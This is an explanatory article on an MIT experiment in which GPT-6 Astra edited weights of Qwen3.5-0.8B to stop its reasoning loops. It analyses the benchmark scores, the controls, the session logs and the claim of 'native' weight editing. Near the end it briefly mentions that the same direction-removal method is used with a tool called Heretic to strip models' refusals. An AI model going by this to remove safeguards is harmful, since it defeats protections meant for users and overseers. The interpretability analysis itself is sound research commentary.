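# GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B and the rise in its MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%

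## The result in brief, and what is needed to follow it

Weight-space programming means having a large language model read and change the weights of another neural network, the stored numbers that determine what the network computes, without training it in the usual way. The term comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's strongest result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, and the small model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers do not claim that the small model learned any mathematics. The unedited model tends to repeat itself until it reaches its length limit, and the researchers' post, quoted in *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026), says the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

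That research blog post, dated 2 November 2026, is by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). They also released the records behind it. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) lists every prompt and reply, the code that Astra ran, its output and the exact difference between the original and edited models, so outsiders could start checking the result within days.

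The Qwen repair was the last of eight experiments. The others mostly involved much smaller networks. In them, Astra named the game or shape that a network had been trained on, repaired a program that drives a simulated car, and wrote game-playing networks from scratch. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that these are different feats under one name. The objection is fair. Astra read raw weights as text in only three experiments, on networks of at most 172,000 weights. It never saw all of Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights this way. Instead, it worked much as an engineer would, writing Python programs to inspect and change the weights, and it could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

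GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than Qwen3.5-0.8B, which struggles with school mathematics. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

### The small model and its loops

The Qwen team at Alibaba says the model has 0.8 billion parameters, or weights, and suggests it for prototyping, research and further training on particular tasks. Syed counts 873 million, of which 752 million belong to the language model itself; the rest include the part that handles images. The Astra edit changes 0.015% of the weights by Syed's count. The MIT post's figure of 0.016% is consistent with a rounded total of 800 million. Anyone can download and alter the Qwen model's weights, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-6 Astra.

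By default, Qwen3.5-0.8B has thinking mode off and answers directly. With thinking mode on, it first writes a long chain of reasoning, ends it with a special marker, and then answers. The extra reasoning often improves scores. The Qwen team reports that thinking mode raises the model's score from 29.7 to 42.3 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, thinking mode lowers the score from 52.1 to 44.0, though it raises the score of the next larger model in the family by 17 points.

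The documentation published with the model (the "model card") contains a likely reason for that fall, though the Qwen team does not explain the fall itself. The team warns that, in thinking mode, this model is more prone to "thinking loops" than the larger models in its family, and may then fail to stop. It advises users to adjust the settings and watch the output so that they can cut a loop short. The fault was therefore publicly known before Astra began. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Astra's prompt also mentioned looping as a possible issue, without saying how to fix it.

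In a reasoning loop, a model keeps rechecking an answer it has already reached. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12. The model works through the problem, arrives at 12, writes that it should verify this, and then repeats the same steps. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a web page that replays the original and edited models side by side, shows the original doing this with the phrase "wait, let me verify…" until it reaches its output limit.

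Loops persist because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and chooses each token based on all the text so far. Once that text contains the same passage several times, the most likely continuation is the same passage again. TabbyML measured this on four recorded loops and found that only 0.4% of the tokens inside them had a probability below 90% in the original model. The model chooses each token with some randomness, but with probabilities this high, it rarely leaves the loop.

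Most small reasoning models do this sometimes. Syed reports that it happens in 22.9% of answers from Qwen3.5-4B, a model about five times as large, when that model always picks the most likely token. In Qwen3.5-0.8B it happens in nearly every answer. Syed ran the unedited model twice on the 500 problems of MATH-500, allowing 4,096 tokens per answer, and the model closed its reasoning in only one answer in one run and two in the other. Takehi and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 words of ordinary English, and 93% of the answers still reached the limit.

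An answer that hits the limit usually gets no credit. A grading program looks for a final result in a marked box and compares it with the correct one. If the text breaks off in the middle of a loop, there is normally no box, and the problem counts as wrong even if the right number appeared in the first few lines of reasoning. A model can therefore reliably reach the right number on many problems and still score close to zero.

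An answer that hits the limit normally earns no credit, but there are exceptions. If 93% of the answers hit the limit, only 7% finished, yet the reported score was 7.9%, so at least a few unfinished answers must have earned credit. This agrees with Syed, who lists the MIT figures as "any correct" scores, which count a correct boxed answer even if the text never finished. A strict score counts only finished answers. The difference is small for the headline result, but it matters when comparing that result with other people's numbers.

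The rise from 7.9% to 48.1% is in thinking mode. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent re-run in which the unedited model, with thinking mode off, scored 44–52% on MATH-500 at the same token limit. The sixfold gain is therefore measured against a badly malfunctioning mode of a model that can solve about half of these problems when it answers directly.

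### The three tests

The headline figure is a score on MATH-500, which Novaknown describes as a 500-question test of competition mathematics. The problems come from the kind of contest that strong secondary-school pupils enter, and each has a single definite answer. A rise from 7.9% to 48.1% means about 240 correct answers instead of about 40.

GSM8K is easier. Its test set has 1,319 word problems at primary-school level, each taking a few steps of arithmetic. A problem might ask how much change a customer gets, for example.

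The model's IFEval score roughly tripled. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as staying under a word limit or avoiding commas. It doesn't test mathematics, so new mathematical skill would not raise the score. Fixing the looping should, because a model that loops fails at any task.

The Qwen team publishes no score for this model on MATH-500 or GSM8K, so there is no official figure to hold against the 7.9%.

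### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they can be adjusted. Two copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B with different weights run through the same steps but produce different text.

A training program normally sets those numbers, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired output, and expresses the error as a single number. It then calculates, for each weight, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with the next examples, perhaps millions of times. Methods that work this way are called gradient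 descent. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that already works, usually with far fewer examples, to improve it at a particular task.

Takehi and colleagues did not allow Astra to write training loops. It had to form a hypothesis about what was going wrong inside the model, decide which weights were involved, and set new values for them by a rule it devised. Training and direct editing arrive at the new values differently, but both produce a list of changed weights, and the model runs at the same speed as before. Even without gradients, the Qwen experiment took computation, practice problems and testing, as Franzen (2026) notes in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

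### How a layer writes into the residual stream

To understand what Astra changed, readers need to know a little about how a token moves through the model. Qwen3.5-0.8B represents each token as a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The vector passes through 24 layers in turn, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and Barry (2026) explains it clearly in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* After the last layer, the model uses the total to choose the next token.

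Each layer adds to the stream twice. An attention step first brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. The Astra edit changes only feed-forward blocks.

A feed-forward block first computes 3,584 numbers from the current stream. These are its activations, and they vary from token to token. One can think of each as the reading of a detector, large when some pattern is present and near zero when it is not, although few of the patterns have tidy names. To each activation belongs a fixed vector of 1,024 weights. The block multiplies every one of these vectors by its activation, sums the results and adds the sum to the stream:

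$$x \leftarrow x + h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_{3584} w_{3584}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at one token, the *h*'s are the activations and the *w*'s are the fixed vectors. The *w*'s are the columns of the MLP output matrix, which is named down_proj in the model's files. The MLP multiplies each column by its activation and adds the results to *x*.

A toy version has a stream of two numbers and a block with two columns, (3, 1) and (0, −2). At some token, the stream is (1, 2) and the activations are 0.5 and 1. The block adds 0.5 × (3, 1) + 1 × (0, −2) = (1.5, −1.5), and the stream becomes (2.5, 0.5). Suppose a high first number is associated with looping. The 3 in the first column raises that number. If that weight is changed to 0, the block adds (0, −1.5) and the stream becomes (1, 0.5). The block no longer changes the first number, and the second is the same as it was without the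 edit. At a token where the first activation is zero, the edit makes no difference.

In the real model, according to Barry, Astra found that the whole vector shifts in a consistent direction when the model loops. This direction is a particular mixture of all 1,024 numbers, so no single number represents looping. Astra's edit changes 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of two layers, reversing what those columns write along this direction. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changes 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

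## The MIT experiment: design and reported scores

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a Python session with the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B loaded and asked it to make the small model better at mathematics without gradients or training loops. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) reports that the task also included repairing repetition. An edit that stops loops therefore fits the task, even if "better at mathematics" suggests a broader improvement.

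Astra could inspect and overwrite any weight in the session, but it had to use up a forward pass to see how the model behaved. A forward pass here is one run of Qwen on a batch of problems or texts. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the MIT post describes these passes as producing answers from both the original and the edited weights, so Astra could compare them.

The practice problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 was drawn. *Self-WSP* (2026), a paper in which Qwen3.5-0.8B edits its own weights, notes that Astra could check its edits only on such practice problems and never saw the test sets. Without that rule, Astra could have tried dozens of edits on the test and kept whichever happened to score best.

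The training and test problems are not fully separate. Yang and colleagues found that 111 of the 500 test problems are near-duplicates of problems in the MATH training set. In their own test of the Astra edit, leaving out those problems lowered the score from 51.7% to 48.2%. The 111 problems may be easier than the rest. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the edit subtracts a single direction in each of two layers and has no obvious way to store solutions to particular problems.

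The researchers gave Astra budgets of 10, 25 and 50 forward passes in three separate runs. Each request counted as one pass regardless of batch size, and Franzen notes that one request could contain hundreds of examples. The budgets therefore limited how often Astra could look at the model's behaviour, but only loosely limited how much practice material it saw. Kundu puts the average batch at 64 problems, which would make a full 50-pass run about 3,200 problems. Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and at first counted passes the same way. Claude asked for 512 problems at a time, and Kundu then fixed a pass at 64 problems.

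Fifty evaluation passes are very few for a blind search. Some gradient-free methods make small random changes to the weights, measure the result and move towards whatever worked, but Kundu notes that they use far more evaluations. Fifty passes are enough to tune a few numbers, such as the strength of a correction, once the editor knows where to apply it. The small budget and the ban on training loops therefore pushed Astra towards diagnosing the fault first. Franzen reports that the 50-pass run took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, of which Astra spent 4.7 hours waiting for a service to recover from an outage.

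### The test settings

The researchers tested the original model and each edited version under the same settings. Kundu, who followed their released evaluation code, lists the settings that make up the MIT protocol:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Thinking mode | on |
| Token limit | 32,768 |
| Temperature | 0.6 |
| Top-p | 0.95 |
| Top-k | 20 |
| Presence penalty | 1.5 |
| Answers per problem | 4 on MATH-500, 2 on GSM8K and IFEval |

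Each version of the model therefore wrote 2,000 answers for MATH-500, 2,638 for GSM8K and 1,082 for IFEval, which has 541 prompts. The repeats are useful because the model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can get the same problem right once and wrong the next time.

Four of the settings govern that random choice. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The program that runs the model turns the logits into probabilities:

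$$p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_i - 1.5\,s_i}{0.6}\right)$$

Here *z* is the logit of token *i*, and *s* is 1 if that token has already appeared in the answer and 0 otherwise. The 1.5 is the presence penalty and the 0.6 is the temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens. The program then keeps the 20 most likely tokens (top-k), narrows them to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 95% (top-p), and draws the next token from that group.

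The presence penalty is meant to discourage repetition. With these settings, it reduces the likelihood of a token that has already appeared, relative to one that hasn't, by a factor of about 12. It can do little against a long loop, because it penalizes a token that has appeared 500 times no more than one that has appeared once. A few thousand tokens into an answer, most words that could sensibly come next have already appeared, and the penalty lowers them all equally.

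The temperature and top-p settings then make the loop harder to escape. Suppose the model gives the next token of the loop a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%, and both have appeared before. Dividing the logits by 0.6 changes these probabilities to 97.5% and 2.5%. Top-p then discards the alternative because the first token alone exceeds the 95% threshold, so the model has to continue the loop. In the loops that TabbyML recorded, almost every token had a probability of at least 90%.

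The researchers did not choose an unusual temperature to lower the original model's score. Kundu notes that Qwen's model card gives 0.6 for reasoning benchmarks and 1.0 for general text tasks. Both versions ran with identical settings, so apart from chance, the difference in scores comes from the changed weights. The comparison doesn't show how large that difference would be under other settings.

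### The reported scores

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited, 10 passes | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| Edited, 25 passes | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| Edited, 50 passes (the Astra edit) | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The 50-pass run raised all three test scores by more than 40 points, including IFEval, even though Astra's practice problems were all mathematical. The largest gain, 53 points, was on GSM8K, the easier of the two mathematics tests. One would expect this if the edit lets the model finish work it can already do, since it can do more of the easy problems.

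Maier classes this experiment as the hard evidence in the MIT post because the researchers measured the outcome over many trials. Maier also points to the last column of the table, which shows that the share of answers running into the limit fell by 60 points as the score rose. Astra's explanation was that the model gets stuck repeating itself, so the researchers measured the supposed cause as well as the result.

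Chance in the testing can't explain the MIT gain of 40.2 points. Kundu's evaluation of a different edit used the same number of problems and answers, and its 95% interval extended about 3.5 points to either side of the measured gain on MATH-500.

The Astra edit scored about 50% on MATH-500 in three measurements that used the same changed weights and the same protocol. Takehi and colleagues report 48.1% in their post, the model card published with the edited model lists 51.0%, and Yang and colleagues measured 51.7%. Yang and colleagues compared their answers with the original ones problem by problem and found that the choice of problems could not explain the 3.6-point gap between their score and the 48.1% in the post. They suggest that confidence intervals based on the choice of problems miss differences in how each team's software and hardware run the model.

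### Finished answers and correct answers

The reported MATH-500 scores are any-correct scores, so they include credit for some unfinished answers. The original model finished 140 of its 2,000 answers but earned credit for 158, so the limit cut off at least 18 of the credited answers.

Under strict scoring, the unedited model could have scored at most 7.0%. Kundu used the strict rule and got 6.7% for that model. The other 93.3% of answers reached the limit, so every answer that finished was correct.

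Here is the same arithmetic for all four versions:

| Version | Cut off | Finished | Scored as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,860 | 140 | 158 |
| 10 passes | 1,744 | 256 | 246 |
| 25 passes | 1,728 | 272 | 282 |
| 50 passes | 662 | 1,338 | 962 |

The Astra edit produced 1,338 finished answers and 962 correct ones, so at least 376 finished answers were wrong. The totals don't show how many of the 962 correct answers came from unfinished text, but most of the gain doesn't depend on counting those. When Yang and colleagues tested the same edit, it produced 747 answers that were both finished and correct on the 426 problems where the original model had looped every time. Those answers alone give a strict score of 37% on the full benchmark.

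The any-correct score roughly measures whether the model ever reached the right result, though it may also count a guess that the model would later have abandoned. The strict score is closer to what a user would experience, since a user who waits through 32,768 tokens of repetition has not really received an answer. Comparing one kind of score with the other can be misleading. If a model puts the right result in a box in 75 of 500 answers but finishes only two of the 500, its any-correct score is 15%, while its strict score cannot exceed 0.4%.

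For the original model and the two weaker edits, in the first three rows of the table, the number of correct answers is within 18 of the number of finished ones. These models are right nearly every time they finish, so their scores mostly depend on how often they finish. The Astra edit, by contrast, finishes 1,198 more answers than the original but gets only 804 more right, or about two for every three extra answers it finishes.

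One possible reason is that the edit damages the model's reasoning. Another is that the original finishes only easy problems, while the edited model also finishes hard ones and gets many of them wrong. Yang and colleagues have evidence that favours the second. They examined 68 MATH-500 problems on which the original sometimes finishes and sometimes loops. When the original had looped and the edited model finished, the edited model was right 97.8% of the time. The original's finished answers to the same problems were right 98.5% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The edit therefore doesn't seem to have damaged the model's reasoning on the MATH-500 problems it can manage.

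### One run at each budget

The table gives scores for three edits, each from a single run. A second run with the same budget might have led Astra to a different diagnosis or a different set of weights, and Maier points out that this design can't show how much the result would have changed. Testing one edit on thousands of answers gives a precise score for that edit but doesn't show how well Astra's next edit would do.

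One run is enough to evaluate the claim that these 131,072 changes make the model finish far more often, because the claim is about a fixed set of weights, which the researchers have published. Whether Astra was lucky to find the changes doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Showing what Astra can reliably do, or how many forward passes it needs, would take repeated runs.

The jump from 14.1% with 25 passes to 48.1% with 50 is weak evidence that a larger budget helps. If the budget made no difference and exactly one of the three runs happened to find a good edit, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the 50-pass run. Another reason for caution is that Claude Opus 5.5 reached 51.4% on MATH-500 with only 10 passes in Kundu's experiment, using a different edit. Claude had an advantage that Astra may not have had, because Kundu's tool also returned averages of the model's internal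 activations.

The IFEval score rose from 21.0% to 49.0% with 10 passes, but only to 39.9% with 25, and to 62.3% with 50. On the two mathematics tests, the 10-pass and 25-pass edits scored almost the same. The nine-point gap between them on IFEval is probably too large to be noise in the testing, since Kundu's comparison of two edits on the same number of prompts had a margin of about 3.3 points. The 25-pass edit is probably worse at following instructions than the 10-pass edit.

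The extra passes may not have done harm. The runs were separate and ended in different edits, and one edit at each budget is too few to separate the effect of the budget from chance variation in which edit Astra chose. Astra's practice questions also tested only mathematics, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem. An edit chosen for its results on GSM8K and MATH problems could score anywhere within a wide range on IFEval.

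IFEval also seems to respond to much weaker interventions than MATH-500 does. With 10 passes, the IFEval score more than doubled, while 87% of the mathematics answers still hit the limit. Kundu made a change equivalent to raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.88 and strengthening the presence penalty in proportion. IFEval rose from 22.2% to 52.2%, but 79% of MATH-500 answers still hit the limit. A modest disturbance of the loops can therefore produce much of the tripling of the IFEval score in the MIT experiment, so the tripling is poor evidence that Astra found the right cause of the looping in mathematics.

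### The Gemma control

The researchers ran the same experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with about a third as many weights as Qwen. Gemma rarely loops. Kundu reports that the researchers used its recommended settings, without a thinking mode, and that only 8.5% of its answers reached the 8,192-token limit set for this model. Its original MATH-500 score was 6.8%, close to Qwen's 7.9%.

Astra could not improve it. The edited versions scored 7.0% with 5 passes, 7.6% with 10, 7.7% with 25 and 7.0% with 50. The best score is 0.9 points above the original, or 18 more correct answers out of 2,000. Kundu's Gemma experiment had a margin of about one point on the same test, and the best of four scores is usually slightly inflated by chance.

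Stopping loops would probably have raised Gemma's score only slightly. The limit cut off 170 of its 2,000 answers (8.5%). By a rough calculation, the score would have risen by about 0.6 points if all 170 had finished and been right as often as Gemma's other answers. The limit cut off 1,860 of Qwen's answers, many of them to problems that Qwen could solve.

The two models started with nearly the same score, but Qwen was failing to finish its answers, while Gemma was finishing with wrong ones. Astra produced a large gain in Qwen but failed to do so in Gemma at any budget. Kundu uses this contrast to distinguish removing an obstacle from adding an ability, and Maier calls it a fair negative control. The result also counts against reading the headline score as evidence that a strong model can write mathematical skill directly into a weak one.

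The Gemma control is weaker evidence about Qwen itself. Gemma differs from Qwen in size, design and its lack of a thinking mode, and it may have had too little mathematical ability for a small edit to bring out more. A closer control would be a model of roughly Qwen's ability that doesn't loop. Qwen with thinking off comes near to that, but the researchers did not report testing the edit on it. The Gemma result makes it less likely that Astra added any ability to Qwen, but a small part of the gain may still have come from something other than stopping the loops.

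### Comparisons the design leaves out

The design can show unusually clearly what Astra did. Maier reports that an audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns in the eight experiments confirmed that it had only the tools each experiment allowed, so there is little reason to suspect that it secretly trained Qwen3.5-0.8B. The main gap Maier identifies is in the baseline. The researchers compared the edited model with the original under only one set of test settings, where the original almost always fails.

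The post omits two simpler remedies. One is to change the settings that control how the model chooses its tokens, or to switch thinking off, neither of which changes the weights. The other is to use an established interpretability method to find and remove the direction associated with looping, which doesn't require a frontier model. The researchers also did not fine-tune the small model for comparison. If one of these methods gave the same gain, the edit would still work, but the score of 48.1% would no longer be a reason to prefer it.

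## What the session logs show about how Astra found the edit

Astra made the edit in one long session, which anyone can follow step by step in the released logs. Maier reports that an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has rebuilt the edited model from those logs. The audit of the session's 1,125 turns establishes which tools Astra had.

The logs contain only summaries of Astra's reasoning, so they are less reliable about why it acted than about what it did. Maier counts the explanations among the weaker evidence in the MIT post. Astra clearly subtracted a direction from the weights, and 33% of the next practice answers were right, but how it got the idea is less certain.

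### From loops to a direction

Astra started by inspecting Qwen's answers. Wang and colleagues write that it confirmed looping was a critical problem. According to Novaknown, 85 of the first 96 practice answers ran to the token limit, so the problem was easy to see.

Astra then needed to know what changes inside the model when it loops. It wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text was a piece of reasoning that made progress, and the other was a version of the same reasoning that went round in circles. Barry describes the next step. Astra ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. It averaged the vectors from the looping texts, averaged those from the productive texts, and subtracted the second average from the first. Finally, it scaled the difference to length 1, which gave the loop direction:

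$$u = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{loop}} - \bar{x}_{\text{prod}}}{\lVert \bar{x}_{\text{loop}} - \bar{x}_{\text{prod}} \rVert}$$

Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 6) on the looping texts and (1, 2) on the productive ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the loop direction is (0.6, 0.8).

Writing the texts in pairs helps because the residual stream encodes much more than looping. For example, a text about trains produces different vectors from a text about fractions. When both texts in a pair work through the same problem, most of that subject matter appears in both averages and cancels in the subtraction. What remains should mostly reflect the repetition.

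Using short artificial texts was one of Astra's better decisions in the session. Astra already had dozens of Qwen's own looping answers and could have used those instead. Wang and colleagues compared the two sources and found the artificial texts substantially more effective. One possible reason is that in a real answer the loop comes after the productive part, so the difference between the average of each part would also include whatever else changes over a long answer.

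Still, eight short texts are a tiny sample, so the direction might have captured a quirk of how Astra writes repetitive prose, with no bearing on Qwen's real loops. To find out, Astra had to change what the model writes along that direction and check whether it still looped.

### The trials

Astra edited the MLP output matrices in layers 15 and 19 of the model's 24 layers. Maier says Astra had traced the looping to a direction that these two MLPs write to the residual stream. Astra varied the strength of the edit. At strength 1, a column of these matrices no longer writes anything along the loop direction. Above 1, the column's effect reverses, and at strength 6 it pushes the residual stream away from looping with five times the strength of its original push towards looping.

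Barry gives the scores, each from a fresh batch of GSM8K and MATH training problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems right |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, strength 1 | 33% |
| Every column, strength 2 | 43% |
| Every column, strength 3 | 48% |
| Random direction in place of the loop direction | 12.5% |
| Top 64 columns in each layer, strength 6 | 55% |

The random edit tested whether almost any disturbance, such as plain damage to two layers, might knock the model out of a loop. It left the model's score about where it had been. If it had raised the score as much as the loop direction did, the rise from 9% to 33% would not have been evidence about the loop direction in particular, and Astra could have skipped its four pairs of texts.

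A random direction makes a good comparison because deleting it barely affects the loop direction. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, and the squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/1,024. Deleting what the columns write along a random direction therefore removes, on average, about 0.1% of what they write along the loop direction.

One weakness of the control is that the random edit probably differed from the real one in size as well as direction. This kind of edit changes each column in proportion to how much the column writes along the chosen direction. Astra picked layers 15 and 19 because they write the loop direction, so they probably write less along a random one, and the random edit would have been smaller unless Astra scaled it up. Testing several random directions, with each edit matched in size to the real one, would have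 been a better control.

The individual scores are also imprecise. With about 64 problems to a batch, 12.5% is eight right answers and 9% is about six, so the random direction may have had no effect. The rise from 9% to 33% is much too large to be chance, but the rises from 43% to 48% and from 48% to 55% could be, because the same model's scores on two batches of 64 can easily differ by 10 points. Astra had good evidence that removing the loop direction helped and that increasing the strength helped more, but much weaker evidence that editing 64 columns at strength 6 beat editing every column at strength 3.

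Editing every column in both layers changes about 7.3 million weights, or roughly 0.9% of the model. Astra cut this to 131,072 weights, the 0.016% that Takehi and colleagues report, by keeping only the 64 columns per layer that wrote the most along the loop direction on looping text. The edit is this small partly because of a choice Astra made late, when a version that changed 56 times as many weights had already got 48% of its practice problems right.

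These figures come from practice problems, which were a mixture of the two mathematics sets. They agree well with the tests that the researchers ran afterwards, so Astra could judge fairly well how good the edit was. The edited model's final 55% lies between its 48.1% on MATH-500 and its 67.1% on GSM8K, and the unedited model's 9% also lies between its two test scores.

### Where the time went

The session lasted 20.3 hours, including the 4.7-hour outage that Franzen reports. According to Barry's reading of the logs, Astra took 15 minutes to find the loop direction and about 8 hours to decide which columns to change and how strongly.

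Those 8 hours used 28 of the 50 forward passes, or about one every 17 minutes. Much of that time was presumably spent waiting for Qwen to write, since every looping answer runs until it reaches its limit. At 64 problems a batch, Astra saw the results of about 1,800 practice problems while it tuned the edit. The longest part of the work was trial and error on a few settings, which the rules allowed because they banned only gradients and training loops. Barry later did this job in minutes with a linear program, a standard optimisation method.

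Astra settled on the final edit after about 10 hours. It spent its last 17 passes testing that edit again and changed nothing.

The re-tests used a third of the budget, but they gave a fairer estimate of the edit's score. Someone who tries many versions on small batches and keeps the best one will usually overestimate its score, because the winner tends to have had some luck with its batch. Repeated tests of a fixed edit avoid this problem. At 64 problems each, 17 passes come to 1,088 problems, enough to measure the practice score to within about three points.

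The re-tests also mean that Astra finished the "50-pass" edit after 33 passes, only eight more than it had in the 25-pass run. This is another reason to doubt that the larger budget explains the gap between the two edits.

### The hint in the prompt

The prompt given to Astra named looping as a possible issue. Takehi and colleagues write in their summary that Astra, "asked to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at math without gradients", identified an issue in the model's weights, which a reader could take to mean that Astra discovered the looping unprompted.

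The prompt's hint about looping probably saved Astra little time. Nearly nine in ten of the first practice answers ran to the length limit, and an engineer who opened a few of them would have seen the same lines repeating. Astra would therefore deserve little credit for noticing the looping even if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

The prompt did not tell Astra how to fix the loops, so Astra had to come up with the paired texts, find the layers and work out the strength itself. The two runs with smaller budgets suggest that this was the difficult part. In those runs, about 87% of the edited models' MATH-500 answers still hit the limit, so if Astra had the same hint, it was not enough.

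The hint about looping may have mattered more by keeping Astra from pursuing other projects. A model asked only to improve Qwen's mathematics might have used its passes to look for faults in Qwen's arithmetic. A few runs without the hint would show how often Astra tries to fix the loops unprompted.

### Did Astra "natively" read and write the weights?

The title of the MIT post says that language models can "natively read & write" neural network weights, and its summary says that Astra fixed Qwen by "natively editing" 0.016% of its weights. "Natively" could mean two things. A model might read the numbers directly, as it reads text, and write out new ones. Or it might choose the new weights itself, without using a training algorithm to set them.

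The Qwen session doesn't fit the first meaning. Astra found the loop direction by running Qwen on eight texts and averaging its activations, so the crucial clue came from the model's behaviour rather than its stored weights. Astra's code then used the weights to calculate how much each column writes along that direction. Reading the weights as text would have been hopeless, because at eight characters per number, the language model's 752 million weights would fill about six billion characters, the length of roughly ten thousand novels.

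Honnibal thinks the post's summary invites the wrong reading. It begins with networks that Astra identified "just by looking at the raw weights" and then moves on to Qwen with the word "Likewise". Honnibal compares this to a stage magician who performs one trick by several methods, so that each performance seems to rule out the explanation for the last. To separate the methods, Honnibal tabulates what Astra could do in each experiment. Five of the rows are enough to show the pattern:

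| Task | Size of network (weights) | Raw weights as text | Python | Running the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network was trained on | 17,000 | Yes | No | No | 4 of 4 right |
| Repair a simulated car's controller | 172,000 | Yes | No | No | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Pick out a sycophantic Gemma 3 | 270 million | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | No | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 right |
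| Repair Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | No | Yes | Yes, 50 passes | MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The repair of the car's controller is the best evidence for the strong meaning of "natively". Astra had the weights as text and a recording of one failed attempt, and it replied with new values for 3.5% of the weights. Maier reports that the controller failed in all 256 episodes before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes after it. But this was one repair of one network, and Qwen is more than 4,000 times as large.

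The Gemma rows show more about how Astra handles a real language model. The researchers gave it pairs of models and asked which one was sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they want to hear. When Astra could analyse the weights with Python but couldn't run the models, it failed in all four attempts. It succeeded only when it could see the models' attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones, for texts it chose. It then got three out of three right, but as Maier notes, guessing would do that one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that Astra could identify the sycophantic model.

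Astra did better in another experiment where it had only code and weights. Maier reports that it correctly identified which parts of three small language models copy earlier text, with no false alarms. These models had at most 7.2 million weights, and Astra used a method that human researchers had already published. So it can learn something about a language model from its stored weights, but the Gemma failures make it doubtful that it could have found Qwen's fault that way.

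Honnibal's wider objection is that Astra used different techniques to write a small network from scratch and to improve a large existing one, so success at one lends little support to the other. A single technique that could do both would suggest a deep grasp of how weights work. Honnibal still gives Astra some credit, and thinks models from one or two years earlier could not have done any of this.

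Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, makes the same distinction more gently, separating what models can do with raw weights when they have no tools from how well they can improve other models once they can run code. Willison finds the first question more interesting, and gave the MIT prompts for the game experiment to Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model that runs on a laptop. It correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking between 46 and 65 minutes for each. So GPT-6 Astra is not the only model that can read a tiny network's weights as text. These results have no bearing on the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is entirely a case of a model using code to improve another model.

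The second meaning of "natively" fits the session better. Astra chose the direction, the layers, the columns and the strength, and its code calculated the 131,072 new values from those choices without using a training algorithm. Takehi seems to mean something like this in a post on X, quoted by Franzen, where he predicts that models may treat weights "like readable, editable code". In the FAQ replies that Novaknown quotes, the researchers defend their test settings but not their use of "natively".

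Even this weaker claim is somewhat too strong. The researchers write that Astra works out what each part of a network does, or should do, and sets the weights to match. In this edit, Astra knew how much each of the 128 columns wrote along the loop direction, but it did not need to know what those columns detect or what else they do, and it set the strength of the edit by watching the practice score. A programmer who repairs code, by contrast, usually knows what the faulty line is for. Franzen adds that individual weights need not have clear meanings the way named functions in a program do.

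The post's summary also describes Astra's abilities as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) disputes this for the Qwen repair. Like Astra, Goedecke would have started by writing some texts that loop and some that don't, comparing the model's internal states, and cutting back the weights that contribute most to the difference. Programmers already use nearly the same procedure to remove a model's refusals, with a free tool called Heretic. Wang and colleagues agree that Astra behaved "like a clever researcher" who applied known methods.

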